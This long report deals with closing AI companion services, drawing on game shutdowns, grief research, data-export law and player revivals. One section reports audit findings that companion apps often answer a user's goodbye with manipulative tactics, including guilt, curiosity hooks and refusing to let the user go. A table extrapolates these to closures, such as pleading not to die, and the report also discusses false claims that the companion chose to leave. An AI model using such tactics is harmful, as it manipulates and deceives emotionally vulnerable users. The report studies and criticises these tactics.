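Under the principle of closure, endings should be explicit and users should be able to start them. In the sketches, the app detects that a user has made social progress, such as contacting a friend despite anxiety, and invites them to consider finishing. The cloud then says that their connection has a beginning, a middle and an end, and that the user will keep the skills they practised. A group ritual then acknowledges that the companion mattered but was not real.

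The principle of restoration is meant for people who keep trying to repair a companion. It is based on the dual process model of grief, developed by the psychologists Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut. In this model, bereaved people recover by moving back and forth between facing the loss and attending to the rest of their lives. The screens prompt the user to "explore a new story" and list things they have done for other people, such as checking in with family.

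The principle of practice applies long before any ending. The app presents role-play as rehearsal for real conversations, and a permanent label and an exit button separate the character from the app, so that users become less attached to characters. The principle of relatedness is to direct users toward other people. One screen suggests writing to a friend they have not talked to for a while, and the next lets them write the message.

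The researchers have not tested any of these screens and present them as material for discussion. The sketches also fit a closure poorly in one respect, because in them the ending follows from the user's progress. A company that has run out of money will switch off the companion even for users who have not phoned a friend, and congratulating them on being ready to move on would be false. To list a user's achievements, the app would also have to search their private conversations. Some users would welcome that, but the operator should ask first.

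The paper's advice to companies is easier to apply to a shutdown. It recommends hiring grief experts, assessing how users will understand a change before making it, and building a "sunset mode" in which the companion can talk about what is about to happen.

### When the companion speaks at its own farewell

A sunset mode creates a danger that game operators never faced, because a companion's goodbye is generated by the operator's model, follows the operator's instructions, and reaches the user through a character the user trusts. When Spike said goodbye in EA-Land, he was speaking for himself. Companions already handle ordinary goodbyes badly.

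Julian De Freitas, who also led the research on Replika's update, and his colleagues tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) summarises the work. In 200 trials on each app, an AI model played a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, 37% of the 1,000 replies used some manipulative tactic to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none, so the behaviour is not inevitable.

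The team then ran four experiments with about 3,300 American adults. In one of them, 1,161 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received either a plain farewell or a manipulative one. The manipulative replies produced up to 14 times more engagement after the goodbye. A hint that the companion had one more thing to say had the largest effect. People who received it sent an average of 3.6 further messages and stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds after the plain farewell. They stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave.

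Manipulative farewells also made people more likely to say they would quit the app and criticise it to others, but a company that is about to close has much less reason to care about that. These participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes. Guilt did not explain why they stayed, but it might well affect someone who has talked to the same companion every night for two years and believes it is about to die.

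The six tactics in the audit suggest what a companion should not say during a closure. The last column of the table below is an extrapolation, because nobody has audited a companion's final days.

| Tactic in ordinary farewells | Share of manipulative replies | What it could turn into at a closure |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | Lamenting that the relationship had only just begun |
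| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | 21% | Saying that it is afraid to die |
| Pressing the user to answer | 20% | Asking for a promise never to forget it |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | Saving a secret for the last night, or for paying users |
| Refusing to let the user go | 13% | Begging the user to rescue it from the company |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Making plans for after the closing date |

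The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

A companion also should not claim that the ending was its own idea, although operators may be tempted to have it do so because Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought a companion had chosen to change or leave seldom tried to bring it back. The claim would be untrue and could feel like the rejection that people in De Freitas's earlier experiment expected to mourn. The company should therefore explain the closure in its own name, and the companion should only repeat that explanation when asked.

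The opposite mistake is to make the companion speak like a legal notice. A character that turns formal in its last week has in effect disappeared early. It can stay warm, recall something the user told it and say goodbye without asking for anything. For a user of Wren who had agreed to the use of stored memories, the last message might be:

> Wren closes at 18:00 UTC today, and I won't be able to reply after that. In March you told me you wanted to start swimming again, and by May you were going every week. I hope you keep it up. Thank you for all the conversations. Goodbye.

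None of this happens by default. Unless the operator tells the model about the closure, a companion will plan a July holiday with a user whose service ends in June. The operator has to give the model the date, the reason and the list of things to avoid. It should also remove any instructions meant to prolong conversations and turn off automatic messages that urge users to return.

Then it should repeat the audit on its own companions. Even if 200 test farewells contain no manipulation, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 600 manipulative farewells among 40,000 users. If 3,000 tests contain none, the upper limit falls to 0.1%, or 40 users. At Wren's prices, the model would cost about $16 with five replies per test. Human review would cost more. The tests should cover many personas, especially the romantic ones.

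### Closure or a continuing bond

Poonsiriwong and colleagues want a clear ending that turns users toward other people. They base this partly on the psychologist Pauline Boss's work on ambiguous loss. They also draw on the dual process model, in which someone who only looks back is stuck, and Robert Neimeyer's idea that people recover partly by rebuilding the story of what the relationship meant. They reject the five stages of grief because they assume steady progress toward an end, but an AI companion can seem to come back.

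Other grief researchers emphasise continuing bonds. They think people often use objects, rituals and memories to keep a relationship with someone who has died, and that this can be a healthy part of mourning. For AI companions, this idea supports mementoes, memorial pages and perhaps a saved persona that the user can return to. Poonsiriwong and colleagues agree that this is a good way to commemorate a companion, but they do not adopt it because they think constant remembrance could deepen a user's dependence.

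Games offer some support for keeping a bond after a shutdown. After The Matrix Online closed, its website stayed up for a time and offered players a memory book with a summary of the story. Myers still had days when he wished he could log in, and he told Kotaku he rather hoped that would never stop. Few people would call that an illness. But the memory book came with no promise that the game's city would return.

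The researchers themselves raise another weakness in the case for closure. Turning people toward human relationships assumes that they have some. Some users in their data had told only an AI companion about their gender identity or mental health, because it felt unsafe to tell anyone nearby. The grief theories also come from Western psychology, and users from other traditions may not see "moving on" as the goal of mourning.

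The two positions differ mainly over keepsakes that can reply. In the dual process model, facing the loss is half of recovery, and a keepsake can help with that. *"Death" of a Chatbot* also recommends letting users keep readable records of the relationship. A printed letter stays the same every time the user reads it, but a rebuilt companion can be almost right. The user who kept reloading her companion's memories went on trying because it came so close, even though it failed each time.

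An operator can satisfy most of both positions by making it unmistakably clear that its own service is ending and giving users something to keep. Users can then decide what to do with it. The operator should not send anniversary messages in the companion's voice, because these would make users wonder again whether the companion had really gone.

### Support before and after the date

Luke Whiting and Max Ockner shut down their chatbot because of what they saw its users going through. The bot, Iris Winter, was an AI tarot reader that chatted with people on Instagram and asked for a few dollars after a certain number of messages. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down* reports that thousands of messages came in and that many of the people writing were suffering. Some were close to homelessness, some mentioned harming themselves, and a small group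 chatted incessantly.

Joe Braidwood and the clinical psychologist Richard Stott closed Yara AI, a therapy app with a few thousand users at most, in November 2025. Braidwood told Lazzaro (2025) in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* that nothing alarming had happened on Yara, but he had come to think AI was dangerous for people in crisis. The company had also run out of money in July, so safety was not the only reason.

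When a service closes because vulnerable people depend on it, those people lose the service. Users therefore need more support when a service closes for safety reasons than when it closes for financial ones, even though there may be less time to provide it. Legal restrictions can also cut off people who depend on a service. Fortune (2025) reports that some apps blocked users in American states that had banned AI therapy.

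Yara had already built software with two modes, one for everyday emotional support and another for moving people in crisis to human help as quickly as possible. Braidwood's rule was that when someone is in crisis, the chatbot must stop and push them toward care. He released the switching software publicly when the company closed. A companion service could use the second mode throughout its notice period for anyone who expresses thoughts of suicide, and have staff available to take over.

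For the weeks around the date, an operator could provide the following:

- **With the announcement:** crisis contacts for the user's own country, in the app and in the email. In the United States, for example, the 988 lifeline also has an online chat.
- **During the notice period:** a forum that other people run on another company's site, so that users can meet before they need it. Asheron's Call's official forums vanished just before the game did, whereas Uru's players had set up their own.
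- **In the last week:** a choice of times for the final conversation, and extra staff to read messages that the software flags as urgent.
- **On the closing day:** a page in place of the app that confirms the service has ended and repeats the contacts and the forum's address. An error message like EA-Land's leaves users wondering whether the fault is on their side.
- **For at least two weeks afterwards:** a person who answers email, since the distress in Do and colleagues' data could last that long.
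- **For several months:** money for the forum's moderators, who will otherwise be volunteers coping with their own loss.

Children need separate preparation, and companies should tell their parents first. Club Penguin had many autistic players, and Rieger remembered parents who told her that their child now had nowhere to go and asked what she wanted them to do. She could point them to the successor game, which the same team had made with accessibility in mind. A companion company without a successor should have somewhere to refer families before it announces the shutdown, such as a supervised online club or a children's charity that has agreed to take enquiries. It also needs to help parents explain the shutdown, because a child may think the companion left over something they did.

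Adults in distress are harder to find. Braidwood warned that no clear line separates everyday stress from serious illness, that people do not always know which side they are on, and that current models are poor at noticing small signs that build up over time. A filter that looks for explicit mentions of suicide will miss a user who writes less each day. The operator should therefore give the crisis contacts and the forum to every user, even those who seem cheerful.

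## Letting users take their data, and deleting the rest

An operator that closes a service still holds a record of what its users did there, and has to decide which parts to hand over, in what form, and when to delete the rest. Players of closed games rarely got any of that record. They kept what they had saved themselves and whatever the owner chose to give away.

### What players took with them

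There.com shut its forums on the day it announced its closure, a week before the world closed. Márquez reports that three days after the closure, the company began deleting its official videos from YouTube. Users responded by uploading their own films and slideshows, which survived because people had made them on their own computers.

Nexon, the publisher of the online game MapleStory 2, was more generous when it closed the game's global servers in May 2020. A month earlier, it had opened an archive where anyone could download the art, including monsters, seasonal illustrations and loading screens (Winter, *MapleStory 2 Sunsets Today, But You Can Download Music And Art Assets*). Nexon also put the music on YouTube. It allowed only personal, non-commercial use, according to the Digital Preservation Coalition. According to Delisted Games' *MapleStory 2*, a memorial page with a farewell message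 replaced the game's homepage.

Nexon did all of this itself, and players could not download their characters. A character file would have been little use to them anyway. The database might record that a character is at level 60 and carries item 11873, but only that game's server defines what level 60 allows or what item 11873 does. Koster (2021), a veteran game designer, adds in *How Virtual Worlds Work, part two* that virtual worlds lack shared standards for art and, even more so, for maps. He also doubts that people would enjoy portable characters, since a wizard throwing a fireball in a Prohibition-era bar would spoil the setting.

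Players can use a saved character again if the same game comes back, as World of Warcraft did in China. Otherwise they have to rebuild by hand, as Uru's players did in There.com. When There.com later closed, some of its users made T-shirts with its logo in Second Life and kept playing cards and driving vehicles together.

### The parts of a companion export

An AI companion is easier to move than a game character because most of what the operator stores about it is ordinary text that any language model can read. A full export would have five parts, one of which operators normally leave out.

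| Part | What it lets a user do | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Reread and search the conversations, and show a new model how the companion talked | How the companion would answer next |
| Memory notes | Give a new service the main facts without starting again | The software that chose which note to use, and when |
| Persona | Recreate the character's name, description and settings elsewhere | Instructions the operator added without showing them |
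| Voice and images | Hear old messages and keep the portraits | Often the right to generate new speech in that voice |
| Model | Generate replies in the same manner as before | Normally the whole of it, since operators rent the model, sell it or go on using it |

Yuan and colleagues recommend that operators supply the records both in a form people can read and in a structured form that other services can import. They also want each export to list what it omits, because users in their study reported missing records. The hidden instructions are the easiest useful addition. They may be only a page long, and without them, a user who copies a persona exactly has only part of the text the model was given.

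The same persona behaves differently on another model because the two models were trained differently. A model writes a reply one token at a time, using its weights to give every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one. The persona is part of the text the model reads, so it shifts these probabilities, but the model's training determines how far and in which direction.

For example, suppose a persona describes someone affectionate who likes to tease. When the user writes that they got home late, the old model might open with a joke 60% of the time and the new one 20% (both figures are invented). Over 30 such messages, the user would get about 18 jokes from the old model and 6 from the new one, and would probably notice within days, even though the persona is identical. Models also differ in vocabulary, reply length and what they refuse to discuss, and services differ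 in how much earlier conversation they pass to the model.

Users can make a new model sound more like the old one. Models tend to imitate the text they are given, so thirty typical exchanges from the log may convey the companion's manner better than a list of adjectives. Someone with the skill and equipment can also train an openly available model on the log, which changes its weights, but the result is still a different model that has learned to sound like the old one.

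### Two years of messages in one file

Li Linlin, a 24-year-old in China, exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years before the service closed. She cried for days and never got to say goodbye, Fu reports. The figure could be a count of words or characters, since Chinese writers usually measure length in characters and English reports often call these "words".

| | 700,000 Chinese characters | 700,000 English words |
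|---|---|---|
| Storage for each | 3 bytes | About 6 bytes, with the space |
| Size of the text | 2.1 MB | 4.2 MB |
| Tokens for each | Roughly 0.6 to 1 | Roughly 1.3 |
| Total tokens | 420,000 to 700,000 | About 930,000 |

Dates and sender names might double the size, but she could still email the file to herself. Without an export, she would have had to copy the conversation by hand. If a phone screen shows about 200 characters, 700,000 characters would fill 3,500 screenshots, which would take nearly ten hours at ten seconds each. Yet when Tencent withdrew the companion characters in its Yuanbao app on 30 June 2026, it advised users in a notice to copy text, take screenshots or generate shareable images, according to Yuan and colleagues. Screenshots also capture only what the app displays. If a service showed just the latest 14 days, as Chai did in the experiment that Do and colleagues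 catalogued, users could capture less than 2% of two years of steady conversation.

Several current models can take in about a million tokens at once, so Li's whole history would fit, though only just if the count means English words. But the model would have to process all of it again for every reply. At the $0.30 per million tokens assumed earlier for Wren, processing 700,000 tokens costs 21 cents. Sixty replies a day would cost $12.60, or about $380 a month, while the 3,000 tokens that Wren's model processes for each reply cost less than $2 a month. Suppliers often give large discounts on text a model has recently processed, but even a tenth of the $380 is more than most companion subscriptions cost.

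Loading the full history may also produce a worse companion. In Fang and colleagues' tests, models gave better replies with sorted memories than with the full raw history. A user who wants to rebuild a companion would probably do better to keep the full log as an archive, write a summary of a few thousand words, and use software that searches the log for passages relevant to the current conversation.

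### How rebuilt companions turned out

Yuan and colleagues read 89 posts on the Chinese social network RedNote, with 3,430 comments and replies, and found accounts of both success and failure. They paraphrased the posts to protect users' privacy. One user's companion could still talk naturally after the move and knew details from earlier conversations. Another's began referring to events that had never happened between them. A third user's companion still used loving words, but the user no longer felt any warmth in them. Someone else said the move was like losing a lover a second time. One satisfied user had rebuilt the character and the shared memories in a new setting, and felt that the companion had returned.

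Users of American chatbots describe similar results in the interviews for *Large Language Lovers* (2026). At least six had moved companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini, Le Chat or a model on their own computer, generally by copying the memory logs and custom instructions. One reported that the companion on Grok said all the same things, "maybe a little less poetic". Three doubted that a companion's identity, or the ease of the relationship, would survive a move. Many also said the companion encouraged the transfer, but this is weak evidence that moving was a good idea, because a chatbot playing a devoted partner is likely to agree with a plan to stay together.

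One teenager in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters. Another thought a character recreated on a different service "would not feel like the same companion I had known". The model usually changes when a user moves to a different service, but not when they open a new account on the same one.

These judgements are hard to interpret because the original also changed over time. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, found complaints of personality drift within a single model version in 22% of discussions about models. Some of the differences people noticed after a move might have appeared even if they had stayed. It would help to have users rate replies from the old and new versions without knowing which was which, but none of these studies did so.

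Some users refuse to move their companion at all. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines the protests over GPT-4o, whose supporters described the companion as inseparable from the model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," wrote one. A perfect export of Rui's chats and persona would not have satisfied this person. Others believe a companion can move. A Reddit user quoted in *"Death" of a Chatbot* wrote that a companion had started on GPT and was now "running in Kindroid", a rival app.

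Moving a companion also takes money and skill. When someone on RedNote suggested rebuilding a companion at home, another user replied that they had no computer, and a third advised saving the records first so that they could rebuild later. For people in this position, the export mainly keeps open the option of rebuilding. It has to stay readable for years, which favours plain text over a format that only one app can open.

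### A record to keep or a companion to repair

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought a loss was reversible went through cycles of repair, and an export gives people the materials for them. One user kept reloading archived letters and memories, which was possible only because that user had saved them. An operator might therefore wonder whether giving users nothing would be kinder.

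The evidence for that is thin. The researchers point out that users stated most clearly whether they thought a loss was reversible when they were asking for help to fix it. People who ask for a fix already believe that one may exist, so the link between that belief and attempts at repair partly reflects who was in the sample. People who rebuilt a companion in a weekend and were content, or who tried once and gave up, had less reason to post. The researchers also did not compare users who had saved records with users who had not.

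The best evidence on the comfort of keeping something comes from families who kept a children's robot. For *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) returned to Toronto-area families who had taken part in a 2021 study of Luka, a small robot that reads picture books aloud. The children, three to six years old in the first study, were now seven to ten and too old for its lessons. Of the 19 families the researchers reached, 18 still had the robot. Twelve spoke of it with affection or concern, and eleven valued it as a reminder of the child's early years. Use had dropped sharply after the first year, but some families still played music on it or turned it on to comfort a child. One parent said that throwing it out would feel wrong, "like throwing away a gift".

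Those families had an easier ending than the users of a closed companion service. Their children outgrew the robot at their own pace, while it still worked, and nobody took it away. When one family let the battery run down, their nine-year-old cried that they had killed it, then calmed down when they plugged it in. Recharging can't bring back a companion whose servers are off. The families had also bought the robot themselves and agreed to two rounds of research, so they were probably fonder of it than most owners.

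The study still suggests that people can keep a reminder of a companion for years without becoming absorbed in it. Luka did the same limited things in 2025 as in 2021, so its owners had no reason to keep testing whether it was still the same. A chat log doesn't change either, but users may compare each new reply from a rebuilt companion with the original.

An operator could therefore supply two files. One would be a readable book of the conversations and images, for people who want a keepsake. The other would contain the log, memory notes and persona, for people who want to move to another model, and would include a plain note that the new model will answer differently. The operator should not advertise the second file as a way to bring the companion back. Withholding it would protect few people, since determined users would rebuild the companion from screenshots anyway and get a poorer result.

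### The right to a copy

Article 16 of China's Measures on human-like AI services requires providers to offer options for copying and deleting past interaction data, such as chat records, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the rules. It also forbids providers to pass this data to third parties unless the law provides otherwise or the person with rights in the data clearly agrees. Providers generally need separate consent to train models on interaction data that counts as sensitive personal information.

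The article sets no format or deadline, so a provider that lets users copy one message at a time might claim to comply. It took effect on 15 July 2026, two weeks after Tencent had withdrawn Yuanbao's characters, though China's general privacy law of 2021 already gave people a right to copy their personal information. The penalties are small. Where no other law sets one, a provider that refuses to correct a breach faces an order to stop the service, which would do little to deter a company that is closing anyway. It also faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, or twice that if someone's life or health has suffered.

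European law has no rule written for companions, but two general laws cover much of what a user might export. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and receive the data they "provided" in a format that another service can read. European regulators interpret "provided" to include what a service observes as someone uses it, but not what the company infers. The 2019 directive on digital content lets consumers who end a contract retrieve other content they created, free of charge and "in a commonly used and machine-readable format", unless that content has no use outside the service.

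| Part of the export | European Union | China's Measures |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own messages | A copy another service can read | A copy |
| The companion's replies | A copy of what concerns the user; a machine-readable version is doubtful | A copy, as part of the chat record |
| Memory notes | A copy, but probably not a machine-readable one if the operator inferred them | Depends on whether notes count as interaction data |
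| A persona the user wrote | Retrieval under the 2019 directive | Depends on the same question |
| The model | Nothing | Nothing |

The exemption for content with no use outside the service applies more plausibly to games than to companions. A publisher can plausibly argue that a level-60 character has no use outside its game, but it would be hard to say the same of a persona, since users paste personas into other services every day. Under the strict European reading of "provided", users would get a machine-readable file with only their half of a conversation. Splitting the log this way would take the operator extra work and make the file nearly worthless, so there is no good reason to do it.

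Timing is a bigger obstacle. A company has a month to answer a GDPR request and can take two more if the request is complex. Soulmate's users had a week's notice, so under European rules the app could have closed before an answer was due. The 2019 directive's duty arises when the customer ends the contract, for example because the company has stopped supplying the service. It is less clear what the company must do when it ends the contract under its own terms. A download button available from the day the shutdown is announced avoids these problems.

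### How long to keep the logs

After the last conversation, the operator's only remaining reasons to keep the logs are to give users time to collect them and to meet its legal duties. The GDPR lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose, but doesn't set a number of days. China's privacy law requires a company to delete personal information when it stops providing the service, unless another law sets a longer period.

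The main danger in keeping chat logs after a closure is a leak. The logs may contain the most private things a person has ever written, and fewer engineers remain to protect them. Storage cost is no reason to rush the deletion. Wren's users receive 2.4 million replies a day. If each exchange takes up a kilobyte, two years of them come to about 1.8 terabytes, which costs roughly $35 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices.

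Wren's notice promised downloads for three months after the companions stop. That gives someone who is in hospital or simply not checking email a fair chance, especially if Wren writes again a month and a week before the deadline. The rest of the schedule could be:

- From the announcement, any user can delete everything at once, after a warning that nobody can undo it.
- On 30 June, when the companions stop, Wren stops using the logs for anything except downloads and legal duties. That includes training.
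- On 30 September, it deletes the logs, memory notes, personas and voice recordings of everyone, including people who never answered.
- By 31 October, it overwrites the backups and tells users that it has finished.

The operator has to keep some records longer. Tax law usually requires a company to keep payment records for years, and a court can order it to preserve chats that bear on a lawsuit. Article 24 of the Chinese Measures requires providers that restrict or stop a service over a serious safety risk to keep the related records. The operator should store all these records separately, name a person responsible for them, and set a date for deleting them.

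Deleting conversation logs does not undo any training on them. The model's weights still reflect those conversations, and the only reliable way to remove one person's influence is to retrain the model without their data. Operators should explain this before users rely on the delete button.

### When the company is sold or goes bankrupt

Under the terms of the Character.AI sale, active adult users would keep their characters and conversations. Someone who tried the app for a week two years ago gains nothing from the transfer, but a new company still receives their chats.

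It would be fairer for the seller to tell everyone about the sale, transfer accounts used in the past six months unless their users object, and delete the rest after a final chance to download the data. Buyers might resist, since dormant accounts make a platform look larger and their chats can train models. Minors' accounts also need a deletion date, because excluding them from the sale without deleting them leaves their chats with a bankrupt company whose staff are departing.

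American bankruptcy law gives users some protection, depending on what the company promised. If its privacy policy ruled out passing personal information to outsiders, the company can sell that information only in a way consistent with the policy, or after the court appoints a privacy ombudsman, holds a hearing and approves the sale. A company whose policy always allowed a transfer in a sale faces no such check. Operators should therefore make the promise early, while they can still afford to, and also promise to delete unclaimed chats if the company fails. China's Article 16 appears stricter because it requires clear agreement before data goes to a third party, but its text leaves unclear whether the buyer of a whole company counts as a third party.

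### Other people in the chats

Two years of intimate conversation will describe many people besides the user, such as a former partner, a sister who is ill or a manager who shouts. These people never agreed to be described, and most do not know they have been. Under the GDPR, the right to a portable copy must not harm the rights of others, and a cautious operator could take this as a reason to black out names.

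Removing the passages about other people would ruin the log and protect almost nobody, because the user wrote those passages and already knows what is in them. The risk to those people grows when the file is shared. Fu reports that some Chinese users tried to upload their histories to other apps to revive their partners, which gave a second company the same stories about their relatives. A community member helped a RedNote user in Yuan and colleagues' study sort and preserve a conversation history, so a stranger may have read it. Operators can reduce the need for such help by supplying usable files, and can remind users at the download that the file describes other people.

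The case for quick deletion is strongest for these people, because they cannot ask for the removal of chats they don't know about. The Chinese Measures also require providers to collect necessary details such as a guardian or emergency contact. Once the service has stopped and no urgent case is open, the operator no longer needs that person's name or phone number and can delete these details months before the logs.

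Companions modelled on real people need more care. Some Chinese users had built recreations of dead relatives, and these personas may include private letters and a synthetic version of the dead person's voice. The user who built the persona has a strong claim to a copy, but a brother or a widow may object to a file that lets anyone make the dead person say new things. The operator would find little guidance in Article 16 or in the GDPR, which does not cover the dead. It could hand over the letters, photographs and recordings that the user supplied, since the user already had them, and delete the synthetic voice unless the person had agreed to it while alive.

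## Deciding what can keep running after closure

A user who downloads every chat and setting has the files but not a working service. To keep the service available, someone has to run it and pay for it, and the owner has to permit this or at least tolerate it. Game companies and players have kept closed games running in four ways, which the table orders by how much control the operator keeps, from most to least.

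| Route | Example | Who runs the game | Who pays | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline edition | Animal Crossing: Pocket Camp | Each player, on a phone | The player, once | On sale since December 2024 |
| Licence to players | City of Heroes | Homecoming, a volunteer team | Donors | Open since 2019, licensed since January 2024 |
| Release of the software | Uru | Its developer, and players on their own servers | Donors | Open since 2010 |
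| Copy without permission | World of Warcraft, on Nostalrius | A volunteer team in France | The volunteers, since play was free | About 13 months |

### An offline edition: Animal Crossing

Pocket Camp is a phone game in which players furnish a campsite and invite animals to visit. The online version was free, and Nintendo made money by selling an in-game currency, Leaf Tickets. Nintendo switched off the servers at the end of November 2024 and released a paid edition, Pocket Camp Complete, a few days later. According to Gematsu's *Animal Crossing* (2024), the new edition cost $9.99 until the end of January 2025 and $19.99 after that. It had no in-app purchases and contained items and events from the game's seven years online.

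To keep its *Animal Crossing* mobile game running after closure, Nintendo had to move the server's work onto the phone, including storing each player's campsite. The new edition did not need a constant connection, and players could bring their campsites but not their Leaf Tickets, Nintendo Wire reported. Players had until 2 June 2025 to transfer their saves, according to Nintendo's *Animal Crossing* page. Nintendo's store page warns that some items are missing and that deleting the app also deletes the save.

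Nintendo owned Pocket Camp, so it needed few permissions to release an offline edition, and its customers paid for the work. The edition should last as long as Nintendo keeps it compatible with new phones. Playing offline suits Pocket Camp because people can enjoy furnishing a campsite alone.

Some companies keep less. *Live After EoS* (Rasidi, 2025) describes "memorial apps" for the mobile games Destiny Child and Grimoire Magic Academy, where former players can look at the characters, hear their voice lines and revisit past events. Destiny Child's players had to generate an access code before the shutdown, so anyone who missed the announcement was locked out. Rasidi also notes that offline editions usually drop characters borrowed from other companies because the licences run out.

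### A licence for players: City of Heroes

City of Heroes closed in 2012, but a group of players secretly ran a copy for years. When the secret came out in 2019, it caused an uproar among former players, and the group released the game's code. Daily Dot reports that more than a dozen player-run servers followed, the largest of them Homecoming. Its volunteers had the original code, so they did not have to rebuild the game from scratch. But they had no right to use it, and the publisher, NCSoft, could have sued them at any time.

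In January 2024 NCSoft gave Homecoming, a player-run *City of Heroes* server, a licence to run the game and develop it further. Neowin's *City of Heroes is officially back* reports that NCSoft still owns the game and charges no fees, though the team had to pay some one-off legal costs. The server remains free to play and is funded by donations. GamesRadar's *11 years after this cult classic superhero MMO was shut down* adds that NCSoft keeps the right to demand that Homecoming shut down, and *NCSoft lets player-made City of Heroes server live with limited-time license* (Carter, 2024) describes the licence as limited in time. The licence does not cover other servers.

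NCSoft gave up very little and got a maintained game at no cost. The licence made the game official, but players could still lose it a second time. It also came more than eleven years after the closure, and only because somebody had kept the code against the company's wishes. If NCSoft had offered the same terms in 2012, its staff could have handed over the software.

### Releasing the software: Uru

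After Uru first closed in 2004, its developer, Cyan, gave players a server program that they could run but not alter. They used it for about two years, until Turner reopened the game commercially. After Turner's version closed in 2008, Cyan got the rights back, and in February 2010 it reopened the game, free of charge and supported by donations.

In April 2011 Cyan also published the source code for the client and for the tools that build new areas, under a licence that let anyone change and share it. Players wrote server software to go with it, so they can now run the game without Cyan's machines, although Cyan still owns the art and the story.

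Cyan also faced the obstacle that Bossa Studios cited over Worlds Adrift, because its client relied on other companies' software for functions such as physics and video. Cyan left that software out and added a clause allowing people to combine its code with it. Anyone who builds the client has to obtain the missing software separately, which takes skill and patience, but leaving it out is much less work for a closing studio than replacing it all.

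The game was still open more than a decade later. It had never attracted a large audience, which may have helped, because a few hundred loyal players need only a small server. Donations on that scale could not have kept a popular game running.

### A copy without permission: Nostalrius

A volunteer team in France ran Nostalrius Begins, a free copy of World of Warcraft that recreated the game as it was in 2004, before Blizzard's later changes. Crenshaw, LaMorte and Nardi (2017) explain in *Something We Loved That Was Taken Away* that such a server combines the company's own software, including the client already on players' computers, with code that volunteers write. The client holds the maps and art, and volunteers can work out many of the rules by watching the game. To take an invented example, if a wolf always dies after 55 points of damage, they write 55 into their server.

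Crenshaw and colleagues studied Nostalrius from April 2015 to February 2016. They joined two related North American guilds, recorded chats and video, read forums and interviewed eight players. Crenshaw also helped lead a guild for several months.

Players had come partly for the company. One enjoyed the rude chat in a beginners' area because the official game's channels had gone quiet. Others were teenagers who had never played the original. The guild the researchers call Roasted Quail was small and friendly until December 2015. By then it had beaten everything available on the server, and its leaders began to focus on speed. They merged it with another guild and chose players for the 40-person fights using RealmPlayers, an outside tool that ranked everyone by damage and healing.

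RealmPlayers did not count supportive moves, such as removing a harmful spell from a teammate, so some players stopped making them and their groups died. The leaders regularly invited a husband and left out his wife, though the couple had joined to spend time together. By the end of the fieldwork, about half of the original core members had left the guild or the server.

The researchers blame a competitive, market-minded culture that players brought with them. Eight interviews from one chain of guilds cannot establish that, and a group in any culture may start to focus on speed once it runs out of new things to do. The study does show that an accurate copy of the 2004 software did not preserve the guild as it was, because its members were used to newer tools and habits.

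On 5 April 2016 the team and its hosting company received a formal notice from Blizzard's lawyers. The next day the team told players that the server would close on 10 April, and promised to release the code and anonymised player data. Before the closure, the guild that had been sorting its members by performance voted on where to go together. Players also filled Blizzard's Facebook pages with complaints, and on 26 April the company replied publicly that it was listening. In August 2019 it opened its own version of the early game, World of Warcraft Classic, to ordinary subscribers.

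### Why owners object

Copyright gives the owner of a closed game the right to keep it closed. In 2021 Atlus, a Japanese publisher owned by Sega, filed a US copyright infringement suit against the people behind a revival of Shin Megami Tensei: Imagine. The game's last official servers had shut in 2016, so the revival was not taking customers from anything Atlus sold. Preservationists' main argument for leaving such projects alone is that an owner who offers no legal way to play loses nothing from a revival.

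World of Warcraft Classic complicates that argument. Blizzard found a market for a version of its game that it had stopped offering twelve years earlier, and a free copy might have taken part of that market. But the fan server Nostalrius had also shown that the market existed. Owners sometimes add that they must act against every copy or lose their rights. Trademarks can weaken if the owner lets others use them freely, but copyright does not lapse because an owner tolerates a fan server. NCSoft has shown that an owner can license one and keep its rights.

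Security is a better objection to publishing server code, which can contain passwords or techniques that a studio still uses in other games. Rasidi, who campaigns for preservation, concedes the risk. He proposes that studios bring back the features, common in the 1990s, that let players connect to one another without a central server. That works for short matches between a few people, but a world with thousands of inhabitants needs a server. Its studio can do what Cyan did in 2004 and hand over a working server program without the source code.

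Cost matters most when a studio built its game to depend on its own servers and must remove that dependence at closure. The European Commission gave weight to both cost and copyright when it declined to require that games stay playable. Campaigners reply that planning for closure during development would be much cheaper. This is plausible, but it doesn't help games that already exist. American rules have made a narrow exception for archives since 2018, letting museums and libraries bypass the copy protection on abandoned online games if they obtained the server code lawfully and keep the game on their premises. This preserves the software for study but does not restore the game to its players.

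Owners also worry about what strangers will do with their name. In 2020 Disney forced Club Penguin Online, an unlicensed copy of its closed children's world, to shut after the BBC found that children there were seeing explicit messages. Volunteers had recreated the game without its paid moderators. An unlicensed copy of a retired AI companion could expose users to similar harm.

### Moxie and the families who owned it

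Moxie is the only well-documented companion to have gone through a community handover, in which the operator deliberately gives users the tools to keep it going. The American company Embodied began selling the 15-inch robot with an animated face in 2020 for children aged five to ten, and many families bought it for an autistic child. The robot sent the child's speech to remote computers, where a large language model wrote the reply. It cost $799 and was still on sale when the company failed, according to Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust*.

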